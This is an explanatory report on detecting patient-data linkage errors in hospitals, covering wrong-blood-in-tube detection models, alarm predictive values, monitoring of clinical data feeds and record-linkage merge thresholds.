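Red cell volume identified only 4 of the 12 mislabelled samples in Barcelona. Twelve is a small number, though, and staff may have noticed those samples because of other results.

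Models do better than people at this task. Lorde and colleagues describe an experiment by Farrell in which 50 laboratory professionals judged pairs of chemistry results, half of them swapped. The professionals were right 77.8% of the time, and a neural network was right 92.1%.

One way to combine staff and the model is to let staff review its predictions. Farrell (2021), in *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence*, tested this on 510 sets of results for salts, urea and creatinine. Volunteers from the laboratory saw the model's prediction and the results behind it, then made the final decision.

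| | Model alone | Staff supervising the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Sensitivity (share of swapped results caught) | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Specificity (share of genuine results passed) | 94.5% | 88.6% |

Of about 255 swapped sets, the model alone would have missed about 24, and staff supervising the model would have missed about 67. The staff also raised roughly twice as many false alarms as the model alone. They evidently overruled correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and were about as accurate as people working without a model.

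People may still have something to add in a real laboratory. The volunteers judged the same numbers the model had used, and people can't weigh six interrelated changes by eye as well as a model can. But laboratory staff can look up information the model lacks, such as whether the patient had dialysis that morning. Farrell concludes that models should decide on their own which results to flag for investigation.

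### Why most alarms are false

In these experiments, half of the results were errors. In practice, nearly all results are genuine, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose one sample in 1,000 contains the wrong patient's blood, and a laboratory uses the model with 90.6% sensitivity and 94.5% specificity. Among 100,000 samples, the model would catch about 91 of the 100 errors and wrongly flag about 5,495 of the 99,900 correct samples. About 91 of the 5,586 alarms would be real, a positive predictive value of about 1.6%. Staff would investigate about 61 alarms for each error they found.

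A more accurate model helps, but most of its alarms could still be false. Farrell calculated that at an error rate of 0.03%, which he considers realistic, only about 3% of alarms would be real even with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

Published positive predictive values depend heavily on the error rate the researchers assume. The German model would have a positive predictive value of about 17% if it caught 80% of errors and 5 samples in 1,000 came from the wrong patient. Sürmeli and colleagues chose the rate of 5 in 1,000 because of the hidden errors Raymond and colleagues had found.

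A Spanish multicentre study from 2025 used an even higher error rate, 5%, in the two outside groups of 800 and 460 requests on which it tested its model. Half of the errors were real, which is unusual and valuable. Sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity 98% to 99%, but the two groups contained only about 63 errors in total. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, count the study among the signs that the field is moving towards broader validation.

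The next table applies each method's published sensitivity and specificity to three error rates. It uses the lower end of the Spanish results, and the German model's specificity is calculated from its 17% figure.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alarms at 5 errors per 1,000 | At 1 per 1,000 | At 1 per 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell's chemistry model alone | 90.6% | 94.5% | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
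| Staff supervising that model | 73.7% | 88.6% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| German blood count model | 80% | 98.1% | 17% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Spanish model | 90% | 98% | 18% | 4.3% | 1.3% |

The error rate matters more than the choice between the last two models. A laboratory that doesn't know its own error rate can't predict how many of its alarms will be real.

### Twelve errors in 22 weeks

The solution is to flag only the most suspicious results. Farrell, Makuni and colleagues did this in a public hospital laboratory for 22 weeks (*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection*, 2023). They trained a model on 135,128 current and previous blood counts, then ran it on 38,187 new ones that had passed the laboratory's routine checks. Each week, they took the five samples the model rated most likely to be errors and tested both the current and the previous sample for blood group and for finer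 red cell markers, which can distinguish people who share a blood group.

Of the 110 samples investigated, 12 were real errors, a positive predictive value of 10.9%. Routine procedures had missed all 12. Farrell says the model detected errors at six times the rate of the standard procedures.

The trial can't show how many errors the model missed, because the team didn't test the other 38,077 samples. The model found 12 errors in 38,187 samples, or 0.03%, and if that is the true rate, it found nearly all of them. If the rate of 3.17 hidden errors per 1,000 found by Raymond and colleagues also applied in this hospital, there would have been about 121 errors, and the model found a tenth of them. Testing a few thousand randomly chosen samples for blood group would have helped to show how many it missed.

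A weekly list is also too late for the patient, since the laboratory has already reported the results by then. The team therefore proposed fixed thresholds for immediate alarms. The stricter one would flag 4 samples in 10,000, and 60% of those alarms would be real errors. In the trial, that amounts to about 15 alarms and 9 real errors. With so few alarms, the share could easily be 40% or 80% elsewhere. Farrell wants more data on the thresholds. His hospital's IT department told him that connecting the model to the live systems would be slow and expensive.

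### A check on whether the alarms are real

Children's blood changes as they grow, so a model for adults might not work for them. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia built its own model for children, which two members of the team describe in another Clinical Chemistry podcast, *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025). They used the same method of artificial swaps, but then tested the model on data with errors as rare as they expect in practice, about 1 in 3,500.

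According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, the estimated share of alarms that were real varied with the threshold, from 1% to 67% or 75%, depending on the type of blood count. Clinicians told the Philadelphia team that they would take such alarms seriously if about 20% were real. The team says it reached that level while missing very few errors, or none. However, the swapped data can only contain the mix-ups that the researchers thought to simulate.

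Some years earlier, the hospital had begun requiring staff to scan a barcode on the patient and on the tube when drawing blood, so the team also ran the model on data from before and after this change. Before the change, the model found errors at roughly the rate reported in the literature. Afterwards it found none at first, and later, with more data, a rate that was above zero but clearly lower. If the alarms had mostly been false, scanning barcodes should have made little difference to them, so the drop is good evidence that many were real, although other things at the hospital may have changed in the same years.

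British experience with technology at the bedside is less encouraging. In the 2022 audit, sites with electronic labelling had 50% fewer mislabelled samples but reported no fewer cases of wrong blood in tube. Small numbers, or better reporting at the sites that had invested in the equipment, may partly explain the lack of a difference. But an electronic system can also print a perfect label for the wrong person if nobody scans or asks the patient first. In 2025, staff had used an electronic system to label 128 of the 932 reported samples for which SHOT knew the labelling method.

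Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad's review, which covers work up to August 2026, finds that studies of AI in laboratories still rely mainly on past data, with fewer live evaluations. The Sydney trial remains the best evidence of what such a model detects in practice.

### Patients without a usable history

Every method so far needs a recent earlier result from the same person, which the laboratory often doesn't have. In Barcelona, 46% to 63% of results, depending on the measure, had an earlier one to compare with. In the German file, the researchers removed patients with only one sample, samples with an incomplete blood count and samples taken soon after a transfusion. Nearly a third of the remaining samples came more than a month after the patient's previous one, which was too long for the comparison. The model could therefore be used on at most about 45% of the original 799,721 samples.

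A duplicate record makes data from the wrong patient harder to recognise. If a clerk opens a second chart for a patient with ten years of blood tests, the software finds no previous result there to compare with a new one, so this check cannot flag a result that belongs to someone else. Emergency patients are likely to be exposed to both kinds of linkage error.

Rosa and colleagues describe the same gap in transfusion laboratories. In 49 of the 992 cases, the error was found only after testing, often when a doctor reviewed the results. The laboratory had missed it because the two patients had the same blood group or because the wrong sample was the first it had received under that name.

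Transfusions also complicate detection, because donor red cells can shift the average red cell size in a patient's blood even when the sample is from the right person. Sürmeli and colleagues excluded all samples taken within 90 days of a transfusion, and they acknowledge that this may limit the model's use where transfusions are frequent.

### Patients who change quickly

Fast-changing illness produces false alarms. Lorde and colleagues describe an early model that ran on live chemistry results and flagged 217 samples. Its developers checked the records of 23 of these patients and concluded that most of the changes in their results had ordinary explanations, such as dialysis, which clears creatinine from the blood within hours.

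These patients matter most for a model that predicts kidney failure. Holding back every suspicious result until someone had checked it would delay the warning for people whose kidneys were failing. Deleting the result is clearly wrong, but how else a system should respond to such an alarm is a separate question.

The same applies to training data. Sürmeli and colleagues suggest running a trained model over the historical file, removing the suspected mix-ups and training again. This is reasonable for a model that detects mix-ups, but for one that predicts kidney failure, it could remove many of the patients with the steepest genuine rises, and the model would then learn too little about them.

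For measures like creatinine, the errors that go undetected tend to have little effect on a model's predictions. If another man's 85 replaces John Smith's 80, a delta check won't flag it, but Smith's computed risk will hardly change. The errors that change the risk most are also the easiest to detect. This doesn't hold for one-off results, such as a positive HIV test or a cancer biopsy. One that belongs to another patient can greatly change a man's care, and there may be no earlier result to check it against.

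### When the old result is the wrong one

A mismatch shows that two samples probably came from different people, but not which of them is in the wrong record. In 58 of the 992 SHOT cases, the error was in the older sample, and it was often discovered when the laboratory tested the second sample required to confirm the blood group before a transfusion.

Suppose the other man's 180 went into John Smith's chart last month and nobody noticed. Smith's correct value today is 80, a fall of 56%, so the delta check flags it. If someone confuses the two men again and another 180 arrives, the check passes it. Staff who trust the overlaid history may therefore reject the patient's own blood. Comparing a new result with several earlier ones helps if most of them are his.

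One SHOT case shows how an overlay arises and how a blood group result can reveal it. A midwife registered a pregnant woman, who was new to the hospital, under a number that belonged to another patient with the same first name, surname and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the date of birth was wrong, assumed it was a clerical error, and changed the details and earlier records to fit the woman in front of her. The laboratory found the mistake because the woman's blood group did not match the one on file.

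So the methods developed for mislabelled tubes can also catch some overlays made at the front desk, because in both situations a new blood sample is compared with someone else's earlier record. In this case the midwife had seen the decisive clue and explained it away, which was harder to do with the blood group. If the two women had shared a blood group, the check would probably have found nothing.

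These checks compare a patient's new results with that patient's earlier results. They are poorly suited to detecting faults that change many patients' data at once, which need a different kind of monitoring.

### Notes in the wrong chart

A note has no previous value to calculate a percentage change from, and many notes contain no name, age or sex to compare with the chart.

In the best-known measurement of this problem, *Minimizing electronic health record patient-note mismatches*, Wilcox, Chen and Hripcsak (2011) estimated that 0.5% of notes were in the wrong patient's record (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.7%). After the hospital's software began to show a pop-up window, the estimate fell to 0.3% (0.1% to 1.1%). Clinicians had discovered only about 10% of the mismatches.

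These rates are close to the 4.3 mislabelled blood samples per 1,000 obtained by adding Raymond and colleagues' two figures, and in both settings staff found only a minority of the errors. But the intervals are wide and record systems have changed a great deal since 2011, so a hospital today would need to measure its own rate rather than assume 0.5%.

The simplest automatic check would compare the sex and age in a note with those in the chart. If notes were misfiled at random, about half would land with a patient of the opposite sex, though almost none would on a maternity ward. The sex check would never catch a mix-up between two John Smiths, and staff are most likely to confuse people with similar names.

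### Language models as chart checkers

A language model could check the whole chart for contradictions. Several studies have tested how well language models find errors in medical documents, and the newest results are strong.

Peter May and colleagues inserted errors into simulated cancer records and asked models and specialists to find them. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports how many errors each found in the complex discharge summaries:

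| Reader | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97.8% |
| o4-mini-high (OpenAI) | 87.8% |
| Cancer specialists, on average | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, run locally | 35.6% |

The strongest model found twice as many errors as the specialists, and newer models have appeared since. Gemma, the kind of model a hospital could run on its own computers, did worse than the doctors.

The inserted errors only partly resemble linkage errors. Targeted Oncology gives the examples of wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that don't fit. A stray laboratory value is much like an overlaid blood result, and a model would be right to notice a creatinine of 180 in a man whose notes describe healthy kidneys. But a wrong regimen stands out because it doesn't suit the cancer described in the same summary, whereas real data from another patient with the same cancer may suit it.

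A misfiled letter is even harder to recognise. It was written about one person, so it is internally consistent, and checking it alone will not reveal the error. A model would have to compare it with the rest of the chart and judge whether both describe the same person, while allowing for the many contradictions found in correct charts.

Other proofreading studies have the same limitation, because they look for errors that a flawless report on the wrong patient's lungs would not contain. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, researchers told four models to look for errors such as typing mistakes, wrong numbers and conclusions that disagree with the findings. RSNA's *Fine-tuned LLMs Boost Error Detection in Radiology Reports* (2025) reports that extra training greatly improves such proofreading. *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for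 Error Detection* sorts the errors in its medical records into wrong organisms, diagnoses, management, drugs and treatments.

False alarms would be a problem here too. Suppose 5 notes in 1,000 are in the wrong chart, and a model finds 97.8% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would find about 5 misfiled notes and raise about 50 false alarms, so 9% of its alarms would be real, a little below the 10.9% in the Sydney trial. Each alarm would also take a doctor longer to check, because a letter can't be checked with a quick test like a blood group.

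Artificial swaps, the method laboratories use, would give a fairer test. Researchers could move real notes and results between the charts of similar patients, at a rate of a few per 1,000, and ask the model to summarise each chart without telling it to look for errors. They could count how often it mentions that something doesn't belong. A second group, in which the model is told to look for errors, would show how much the instruction affects detection.

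### Scans and heart tracings

Comparing new data with old should also work for scans and heart tracings, because bodies are distinctive. A chest X-ray, for example, shows the shape of the ribs, old fractures and any pacemaker. The sleep-disorder models with inflated scores apparently got them by recognising individual sleepers, and a hospital could use the same ability to check whether a new recording comes from the person named on it.

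The evidence for this is indirect, because those models had been given other segments of the same night, recorded with the same equipment, whereas a hospital would have to recognise a patient across years, machines and illnesses. A heart attack between two ECGs may change the tracing as much as a different patient would, and an operation can do the same to an X-ray. A patient's first scan has no earlier one to compare it with. In radiology, the report can sometimes reveal the mismatch instead, for example when it describes a missing kidney and the new scan shows two.

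## Can a broken data feed be noticed while the model is running?

An integration fault repeats across many patients, so software can look for it in the daily stream of data without comparing any one patient with their past. However, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA, had a plan for surveillance after release. Some hospitals have built their own monitoring systems. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes a framework that Stanford's hospitals now use, which includes watching for unintended effects when the surrounding IT changes.

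QRISK2's mistranslated codes went unnoticed for seven years and the VA's wrong drug numbers for more than two. Simple checks, different for each error, would probably have caught both sooner.

### Six checks

The simplest check counts messages and empty fields. If a security certificate expires and the laboratory's results stop arriving, the count of messages falls to zero. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of check for a live model at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The model estimates which inpatients need palliative care and runs about 80,000 times a day on 126 inputs. The team monitors the number of runs and the share of missing values for each input. Counting would not have caught the VA's fault, because every message arrived with a drug number.

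A second check compares each code, unit and value with a list of those allowed. When amiodarone's code changed in Boston, this check would have flagged the new code on the first day a doctor used it, instead of more than three years later. It would also stop a creatinine of 180 milligrams per decilitre. But if a translation table swaps the blood thinner warfarin with an antacid, the check passes both codes because both are on the list.

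The swap may still show up in the distribution of inputs, such as how often each drug appears or a test's average result. If 4% of patients normally take warfarin and 1% take the antacid, the recorded shares switch overnight. The shares don't change if the drugs are equally common, even though individual charts are wrong. At the Mayo Clinic, a team using this kind of monitoring noticed that tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were gradually becoming rarer in the model's data. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was not in the training data, so the team added it to the model's list of codes.

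Monitoring the model's scores, or the share of patients who trigger an alert, also covers the software between the inputs and the result, so it can catch a programming error that miscalculates the rise in creatinine from two correct values. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that in six of seven sessions with people who run machine learning systems, practitioners used the model's predictions as their main, catch-all signal of trouble. Scores are a poor signal when a fault raises some and lowers others. QRISK2's errors went in both directions, so the average score at a practice might hardly have changed.

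Developers can also test the whole pipeline by entering an invented patient in the source system and comparing the resulting score with the correct one. For QRISK2, the online calculator could have supplied the correct scores, and one invented patient for each relevant diagnosis would have exposed the missing codes. But invented patients cover only the situations their designer thought of. The VA's fault arose only when the mail-order pharmacy processed a prescription together with at least one other, so an invented patient with a single prescription would not have revealed it.

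The most direct check compares the record the model received with the same record at its source. Oracle Health's own records listed the right drugs, so comparing a few hundred prescriptions with the VA's repository would have revealed the wrong numbers. This check cannot find an error already in the source. If a nurse labels a tube with the wrong name, the laboratory and the EHR both record the result under the wrong patient.

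### How small a fault, and how soon?

Suppose a model receives 5,000 prescription records a day, and 2% of them normally lack a drug code. That share varies by chance from day to day, with a standard error (the typical size of the variation) of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A common rule raises an alarm when the share is three standard errors from normal, so here it can catch a rise to about 2.6% in a single day.

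If a fault removes the code from only five more records a day, the share of records without it rises by 0.1 percentage points. For that rise to equal three standard errors, the monitor needs 9 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001² records, or about 176,000. Collecting them takes 35 days, by which time the fault has damaged about 175 prescriptions. Even then, the chance of an alarm is only about one half, because random variation is as likely to keep the measured share below the limit as to push it above. A 90% chance would take about 72 days.

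The calculation also assumes that the monitor pools exactly the days since the fault began, but nobody knows that date in advance. A monitor that checked each day separately would take more than three months, on average, to flag this fault. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up each day's excess over the normal level, would flag it in roughly four weeks with about as few false alarms, because small, persistent excesses accumulate. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for overseeing AI that coordinates patients' care, uses this method to detect slow changes in the data.

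Comparing records with their source finds small faults much faster, because the two normally disagree so rarely that even one disagreement suggests a fault. If software compares 300 random records a day with the pharmacy's own, it has a 26% chance each day of finding a fault that affects one record in 1,000, and takes about four days on average. Comparing all 5,000 would find it on the first day. The comparison can be difficult because the source may belong to another organisation or use different codes. Different codes require a translation table, which can itself be wrong.

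False alarms limit how sensitive any of these rules can be. A three-standard-error rule flags about one normal day in 370 by chance. Applied daily to the Mayo model's 126 inputs, it would give a false alarm about every three days, and more often in practice, because weekends and holidays differ from ordinary days. The Mayo team's display turns an input's graph red if the input's long-run drift is significant at the 5% level, so about six of the 126 graphs would be red even if nothing had changed.

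### Why watching accuracy is slow

Checking whether a model's predictions come true is a slow way to detect a fault. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a week as likely to die within 90 days, and 20% of them do. A fault in its inputs then lowers that share to 15%. Under the same rule, detecting the drop takes 576 flagged patients, or almost six weeks' worth, plus 90 days for the last of their outcomes. The alarm comes more than four months after the fault began. For a model that predicts death within a year, the delay is more than a year.

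Hospitals also take time to record outcomes. In Toronto, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues updated a model with data from the previous 60 days, partly to allow for these delays (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025). The Mayo team did not collect outcomes because that required a separate data pipeline, which it planned to build but set aside as other work came in. It monitored the model's scores instead.

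The outcomes used to check a model may come through the same broken feed as its inputs. If an interface drops creatinine results, a kidney model has no rise to detect and gives low scores. The hospital identifies kidney failure from the same results, so it also records fewer cases. The low scores then appear correct, and the model's measured accuracy may not fall.

### Counting alerts

Most of the evidence on detecting real faults comes from alerts that hand-written rules generate. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked back over five years of monthly and weekly counts for 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. An expert examined a graph of each alert and picked out 21 with odd patterns. The team then investigated all 21:

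| Finding | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Real fault | 4 |
| Change with an ordinary explanation | 8 |
| Could not be settled | 9 |

Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four faults. A reminder to give flu vaccines before discharge was absent for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on each season was on leave. An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin had appeared 60 to 100 times a month. It appeared fewer than ten times a month after staff changed a drug list and doctors began to pick a record that the rule did not cover. Three of the four faults reduced or stopped an alert, which Wright and colleagues call particularly difficult to detect. Nine cases remained unsettled, partly because edits to a rule overwrote its earlier version. Kassakian and colleagues think cases caught in near real time would be much easier to explain.

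Kassakian and colleagues also tried an automatic method on the 154 alerts with a steady enough history. It flagged an alert if a count was more than three standard deviations from its average, or if the counts showed one of three subtler patterns, such as eight in a row on the same side of the average. It flagged 62 alerts, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had marked. They report a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%.

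Those figures measure how often the software agreed with the expert's visual judgment, not how often it found real faults. At most four of the 62 flagged alerts, or about 6%, were confirmed faults. The true number may be higher, because some of the unsettled cases may have been real and nobody investigated the 44 alerts that only the software flagged. Some of those 44 were probably flagged by chance, since over three years of monthly counts, about one in nine alerts whose underlying rate never changes will have eight consecutive months on the same side of its average. The software missed one pattern, in an alert that appeared fewer than ten times a day, where a single unusual day did not exceed the limit.

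Whether monitoring detects a fault depends on how suddenly the fault develops as well as on its size. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical methods on four Boston alerts known to have failed. Five of the methods detected the faults in a lead-test reminder for children and a pneumococcal vaccination reminder. Only the sixth detected the fault in the amiodarone alert, probably because the number of alerts fell slowly and methods that look for sudden changes can easily miss a gradual decline.

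These were real faults, but researchers studied them afterwards, so neither study shows how quickly a live monitor would have raised an alarm.

### Watching a model's data

Subasri and colleagues used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that estimates, every 24 hours, the risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. They then simulated its use on later records. Without using patient outcomes, their detector compares the pattern of the model's predicted risks in the latest 14 days with that in older data, and warns if the difference is too large to be chance. They chose this method because it did best on artificial faults, which they created by adding random noise or swapping inputs.

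On real data, the detector found two falls in the use of blood tests at one hospital, around 2015 and 2018. One test helps to diagnose heart failure and the other blood clots. With these changes, the model's AUROC for patients with lung and airway diseases fell by 0.12. The detector also found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but found none when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. Long windows help to detect small, steady faults but dilute the signal from short ones. The detector did not flag a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals, perhaps because the switch barely affected the predicted risks.

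These changes probably occurred because doctors were ordering fewer of the tests. The feed was not broken, since earlier checks had found the extracted data 98% to 100% accurate. But the detector could not distinguish a drop in orders from a feed that lost the same number of results. That would require a comparison with the laboratory's own count. The article does not report a false-alarm rate or a detection delay in days.

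The best evidence from a running model comes from the Mayo Clinic. Four team members took monthly turns checking the display every Monday and Thursday, which took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong. A fault that began just after Thursday's check could run for four days before anyone looked. Most errors they found were technical, such as a database that was unavailable during nightly updates. They logged the troponin repair on 30 July 2021, at about the time the display came into use, but not the date the laboratory code changed. The model had been running since 2018, so the fault could have been weeks or years old.

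Faust and colleagues report that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day over the two years and call this functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points, which is a lot for a model whose scores mostly lie near zero. The display's two-week graphs would show a rise of only 0.07 points. Its comparison with the training data would show more, but somebody would still have to decide that the difference mattered.

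Live monitoring has begun in radiology too. Leeds Teaching Hospitals, an NHS trust in England, reports that its pilot of a monitoring service called FAMOS found patterns in image flaws and let staff deal with problems upstream of the AI. The trust does not give the number of false alarms in its account. Much of the earlier research is narrower than a hospital needs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of the service, reports that most earlier proposals deal with one aspect of monitoring at a time.

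### When the numbers change and nothing is broken

A monitor detects change, but most changes in a hospital are not faults. In a 2023 review of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found one whose frequency had risen sharply in April. It warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not suit the infection. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that the cause was the hospital's decision, at about that time, to end universal masking for COVID-19. Finding this explanation took separate discussions with two groups of staff because a panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the alert.

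Better record-keeping can have the same effect. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one of them, all three models gave slightly more alerts over the years, although the diseases were no more common and the AUROC stayed similar. The researchers think this was probably because the number of observations in each patient's record grew. Most of the extra alerts were false, which was a nuisance for staff that could not be seen from the AUROC. Alerts did not rise at the other hospital.

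Dolin and colleagues propose testing separately whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse. This is sensible for slow changes in patients or practice. For a broken feed, the second test has the delays described above, so a team that waits for it before investigating a sudden change will leave the fault running. Looking for the cause immediately is usually better than waiting. At the Mayo Clinic, the cause was a single laboratory code.

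### One wrong chart among 5,000

These checks are not much use against a single false match. Suppose 5,000 creatinine results arrive in a day with a standard deviation of 60 micromoles per litre, so the standard error of their average is about 0.85. If another man's result of 180 replaces John Smith's 80, the average rises by 0.02. Often the average doesn't change at all, because an overlay puts a real result in the wrong chart and the same results are still averaged. Random false matches could affect hundreds of patients without changing any input's distribution.

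Monitors that judge one case at a time have a different weakness, because a case can look normal and still belong to the wrong patient. A 2026 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a method that estimates how uncertain a brain-bleed detector is about each scan, so that doctors know when to distrust it. The detector gives a confident answer on a clear scan of the wrong person, so the method would not flag the error. Checks against the patient's own history, like those laboratories use to catch mislabelled blood, remain the better tool for these errors.

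A faulty matching rule is easier to notice than a single false match because it affects everybody. In Harron's example, the loose threshold produces about twice as many links as the strict one, so a hospital that counts its automatic links each day would immediately see a jump if the threshold changed from strict to loose. A daily count of new charts would show if the software suddenly stopped recognising returning patients.

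Monitoring each subgroup separately catches faults that are too diluted to notice in the total. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 daily prescriptions come from one clinic, and a fault there raises the share of its prescriptions without a drug code from 2% to 10%. The overall share rises by only 0.4 points, which is below the one-day limit of 0.6 points. For the clinic alone, three standard errors are 2.7 points, so the 8-point jump is obvious on the first day. Grouping records by the laboratory, clinic or interface they came from is especially useful because faults tend to enter through one of these sources. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that a single site accounted for most of the rise in the isolation alert.

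Monitoring by patient group is useful because linkage already fails more often for some groups, such as homeless patients, so a fault that makes matching worse may affect them first. A hospital could track the share of each group's new results that the index fails to match. This works only where the group is recorded, and many records lack the patient's ethnicity. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. With 126 inputs and 20 groups, a hospital would run 2,520 tests a day, of which about seven would exceed three standard errors by chance. Small faults also take longer to detect in small groups. At 250 records a day, the clinic would take almost two years to collect the 176,000 records needed to detect a rise of 0.1 points.

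## What should a clinical AI system do when a link is uncertain or found to be wrong?

In the earlier example, a laboratory message that matched an index entry on sex, birth date and surname but not postcode had a 45% chance of belonging to that patient. Hospital software usually either files such a result in the chart or leaves it out. Either way, the 45% probability is not kept, so a model that reads the chart later cannot account for the uncertainty.

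### Best link or match probability

Researchers who link whole files face the same choice, and *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* compares the two options on real data. The study covered 20,924 admissions to children's intensive care units at two English hospitals. Using full identifiers and manual checks, the researchers found that 1,496 of these admissions involved a bloodstream infection picked up in the unit. They then linked the admissions to the laboratory records again using only sex, birth date and a code for the sound of the surname.

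One method accepted the candidate with the highest match weight if it passed a threshold. The other kept the match probabilities. It counted an infection if the probability was above 0.9 and none if it was below 0.2. For admissions in between, it combined the probability with how often similar children had infections, then filled in a yes or a no. It did this five times, so the differences between the five versions reflected the uncertainty.

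| Method | Infections found | Bias | Gap between the hospitals, per 1,000 bed-days | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True links | 1,496 | | 4.53 | |
| Best link, threshold with the fewest errors | 1,316 | −12% | 3.14 | −31% |
| Best link, threshold that balances false and missed matches | 1,287 | −14% | 3.25 | −28% |
| Match probabilities, relying mostly on the candidate links | 1,481 | −1% | 4.31 | −5% |
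| Match probabilities, relying mostly on similar children | 1,457 | −3% | 4.18 | −8% |

Accepting only likely links can undercount infections. If ten admissions each have a 45% chance of truly matching an infection record, about 4.5 of them are expected to have had an infection, but this method counts none. The 95% interval calculated from the match probabilities (11.61 to 13.89) contained the true rate of 12.88 infections per 1,000 bed-days, while the interval from the best links (10.72 to 11.95) did not.

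Using link probabilities instead of only the best links did not help with every kind of error. In one simulation, laboratory records from one hospital were five times as likely to contain mistakes as those from the other. Using the best links overstated the gap between the hospitals by 98%, and using the probabilities overstated it by 108% to 112%. In another simulation, mistakes were concentrated in the records of children with an infection. Of 1,000 infections, 364 were identified using the best links and 684 or 217 using the probabilities, depending on the setting. The probabilities reflect uncertainty about the links well only if the software's assumptions about where mistakes occur are realistic.

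These comparisons were also a best case, because the researchers calculated the weights and probabilities from the true links, whereas a hospital has to estimate them.

### Estimating the share of false links

*False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* describes a way to check those estimates without knowing which links are correct. The researchers add invented records to the larger of two files and run the linkage as usual. Because the invented records belong to no real person, any link to one is false.

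Suppose a hospital links 10,000 patients to a register of 200,000 people, after adding 20,000 invented entries to the register. The software links 9,000 patients to real entries and 18 to invented ones. There are ten times as many real entries as invented ones, so about 180 of the 9,000 links to real entries, or 2%, are probably false.

The researchers tested this on Italian and American surveys in which an identifier revealed the true pairs. Estimates from the invented records were off by an average of about 15% of the true share of false links, while estimates based on the linkage programs' own probabilities were off by 20% to 200%. In one simulation with files of 100,000 and 200,000 records, 28% of the links were false. The invented records gave an estimate of about 30%, and the program's probabilities implied about 4%. Software that merged charts using such overconfident probabilities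 would combine thousands that belong to different people.

The method assumes that invented records are falsely linked as often as real ones. Twins probably break this assumption, because a real twin resembles a patient far more closely than an invented stranger does. Small shares of false matches are also harder to estimate. In one Italian test, the method estimated a share of about 17% when the true share was about 7%, so its estimates may be unreliable for hospitals where the share is below 1%.

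Used with care, the estimated share of false links can show when to abandon a linkage. On the Italian data, one program had an estimated false share of 75%, and 65% even at its strictest setting. On Dutch birth records, three programs each had an estimated share of 1% or less. A hospital could run the test overnight on a copy of its patient index to keep invented patients out of the live one. The test would estimate how often the hospital's links are wrong but would not identify which ones.

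### When to merge

Let p be the probability that two records belong to the same person. Merging them costs something only if they don't, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false merge. Keeping them apart costs p × C_missed on average. Merging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. The default settings of the linkage programs in the Italian tests correspond to this value. In a hospital, a false merge is usually worse because it affects two people and their data is slow to separate, whereas staff can still join two separate charts later. If a false merge is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 0.9, and the message with a 45% chance stays separate.

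Besides merging the records or keeping them apart, the system can often ask the patient about a previous address or have a clerk check. If a missed merge has a loss of 1, a false merge 9 and a reliable check 0.2, then for the 45% message the expected loss is 4.95 for merging, 0.45 for keeping the records apart and 0.2 for checking. Checking has the lowest expected loss for every pair with a match probability between 20% and about 98%, so the threshold of 0.9 matters only when nobody is available to check.

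How much harm each error would do is a judgement that depends on what the link is for. Suppose the other record lists a penicillin allergy, and giving penicillin to an allergic patient is 19 times as harmful as needlessly choosing another drug. The threshold for a warning is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The same 45% link therefore justifies an allergy warning but not merging the charts.

### Showing a link without merging

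If software stores a probable link as a separate statement, it can warn the doctor without changing either chart. The screen might read "Possible second record, 45%: penicillin allergy. Confirm previous address." Since the second record may belong to another patient, the software should show only what the decision requires until someone confirms the link.

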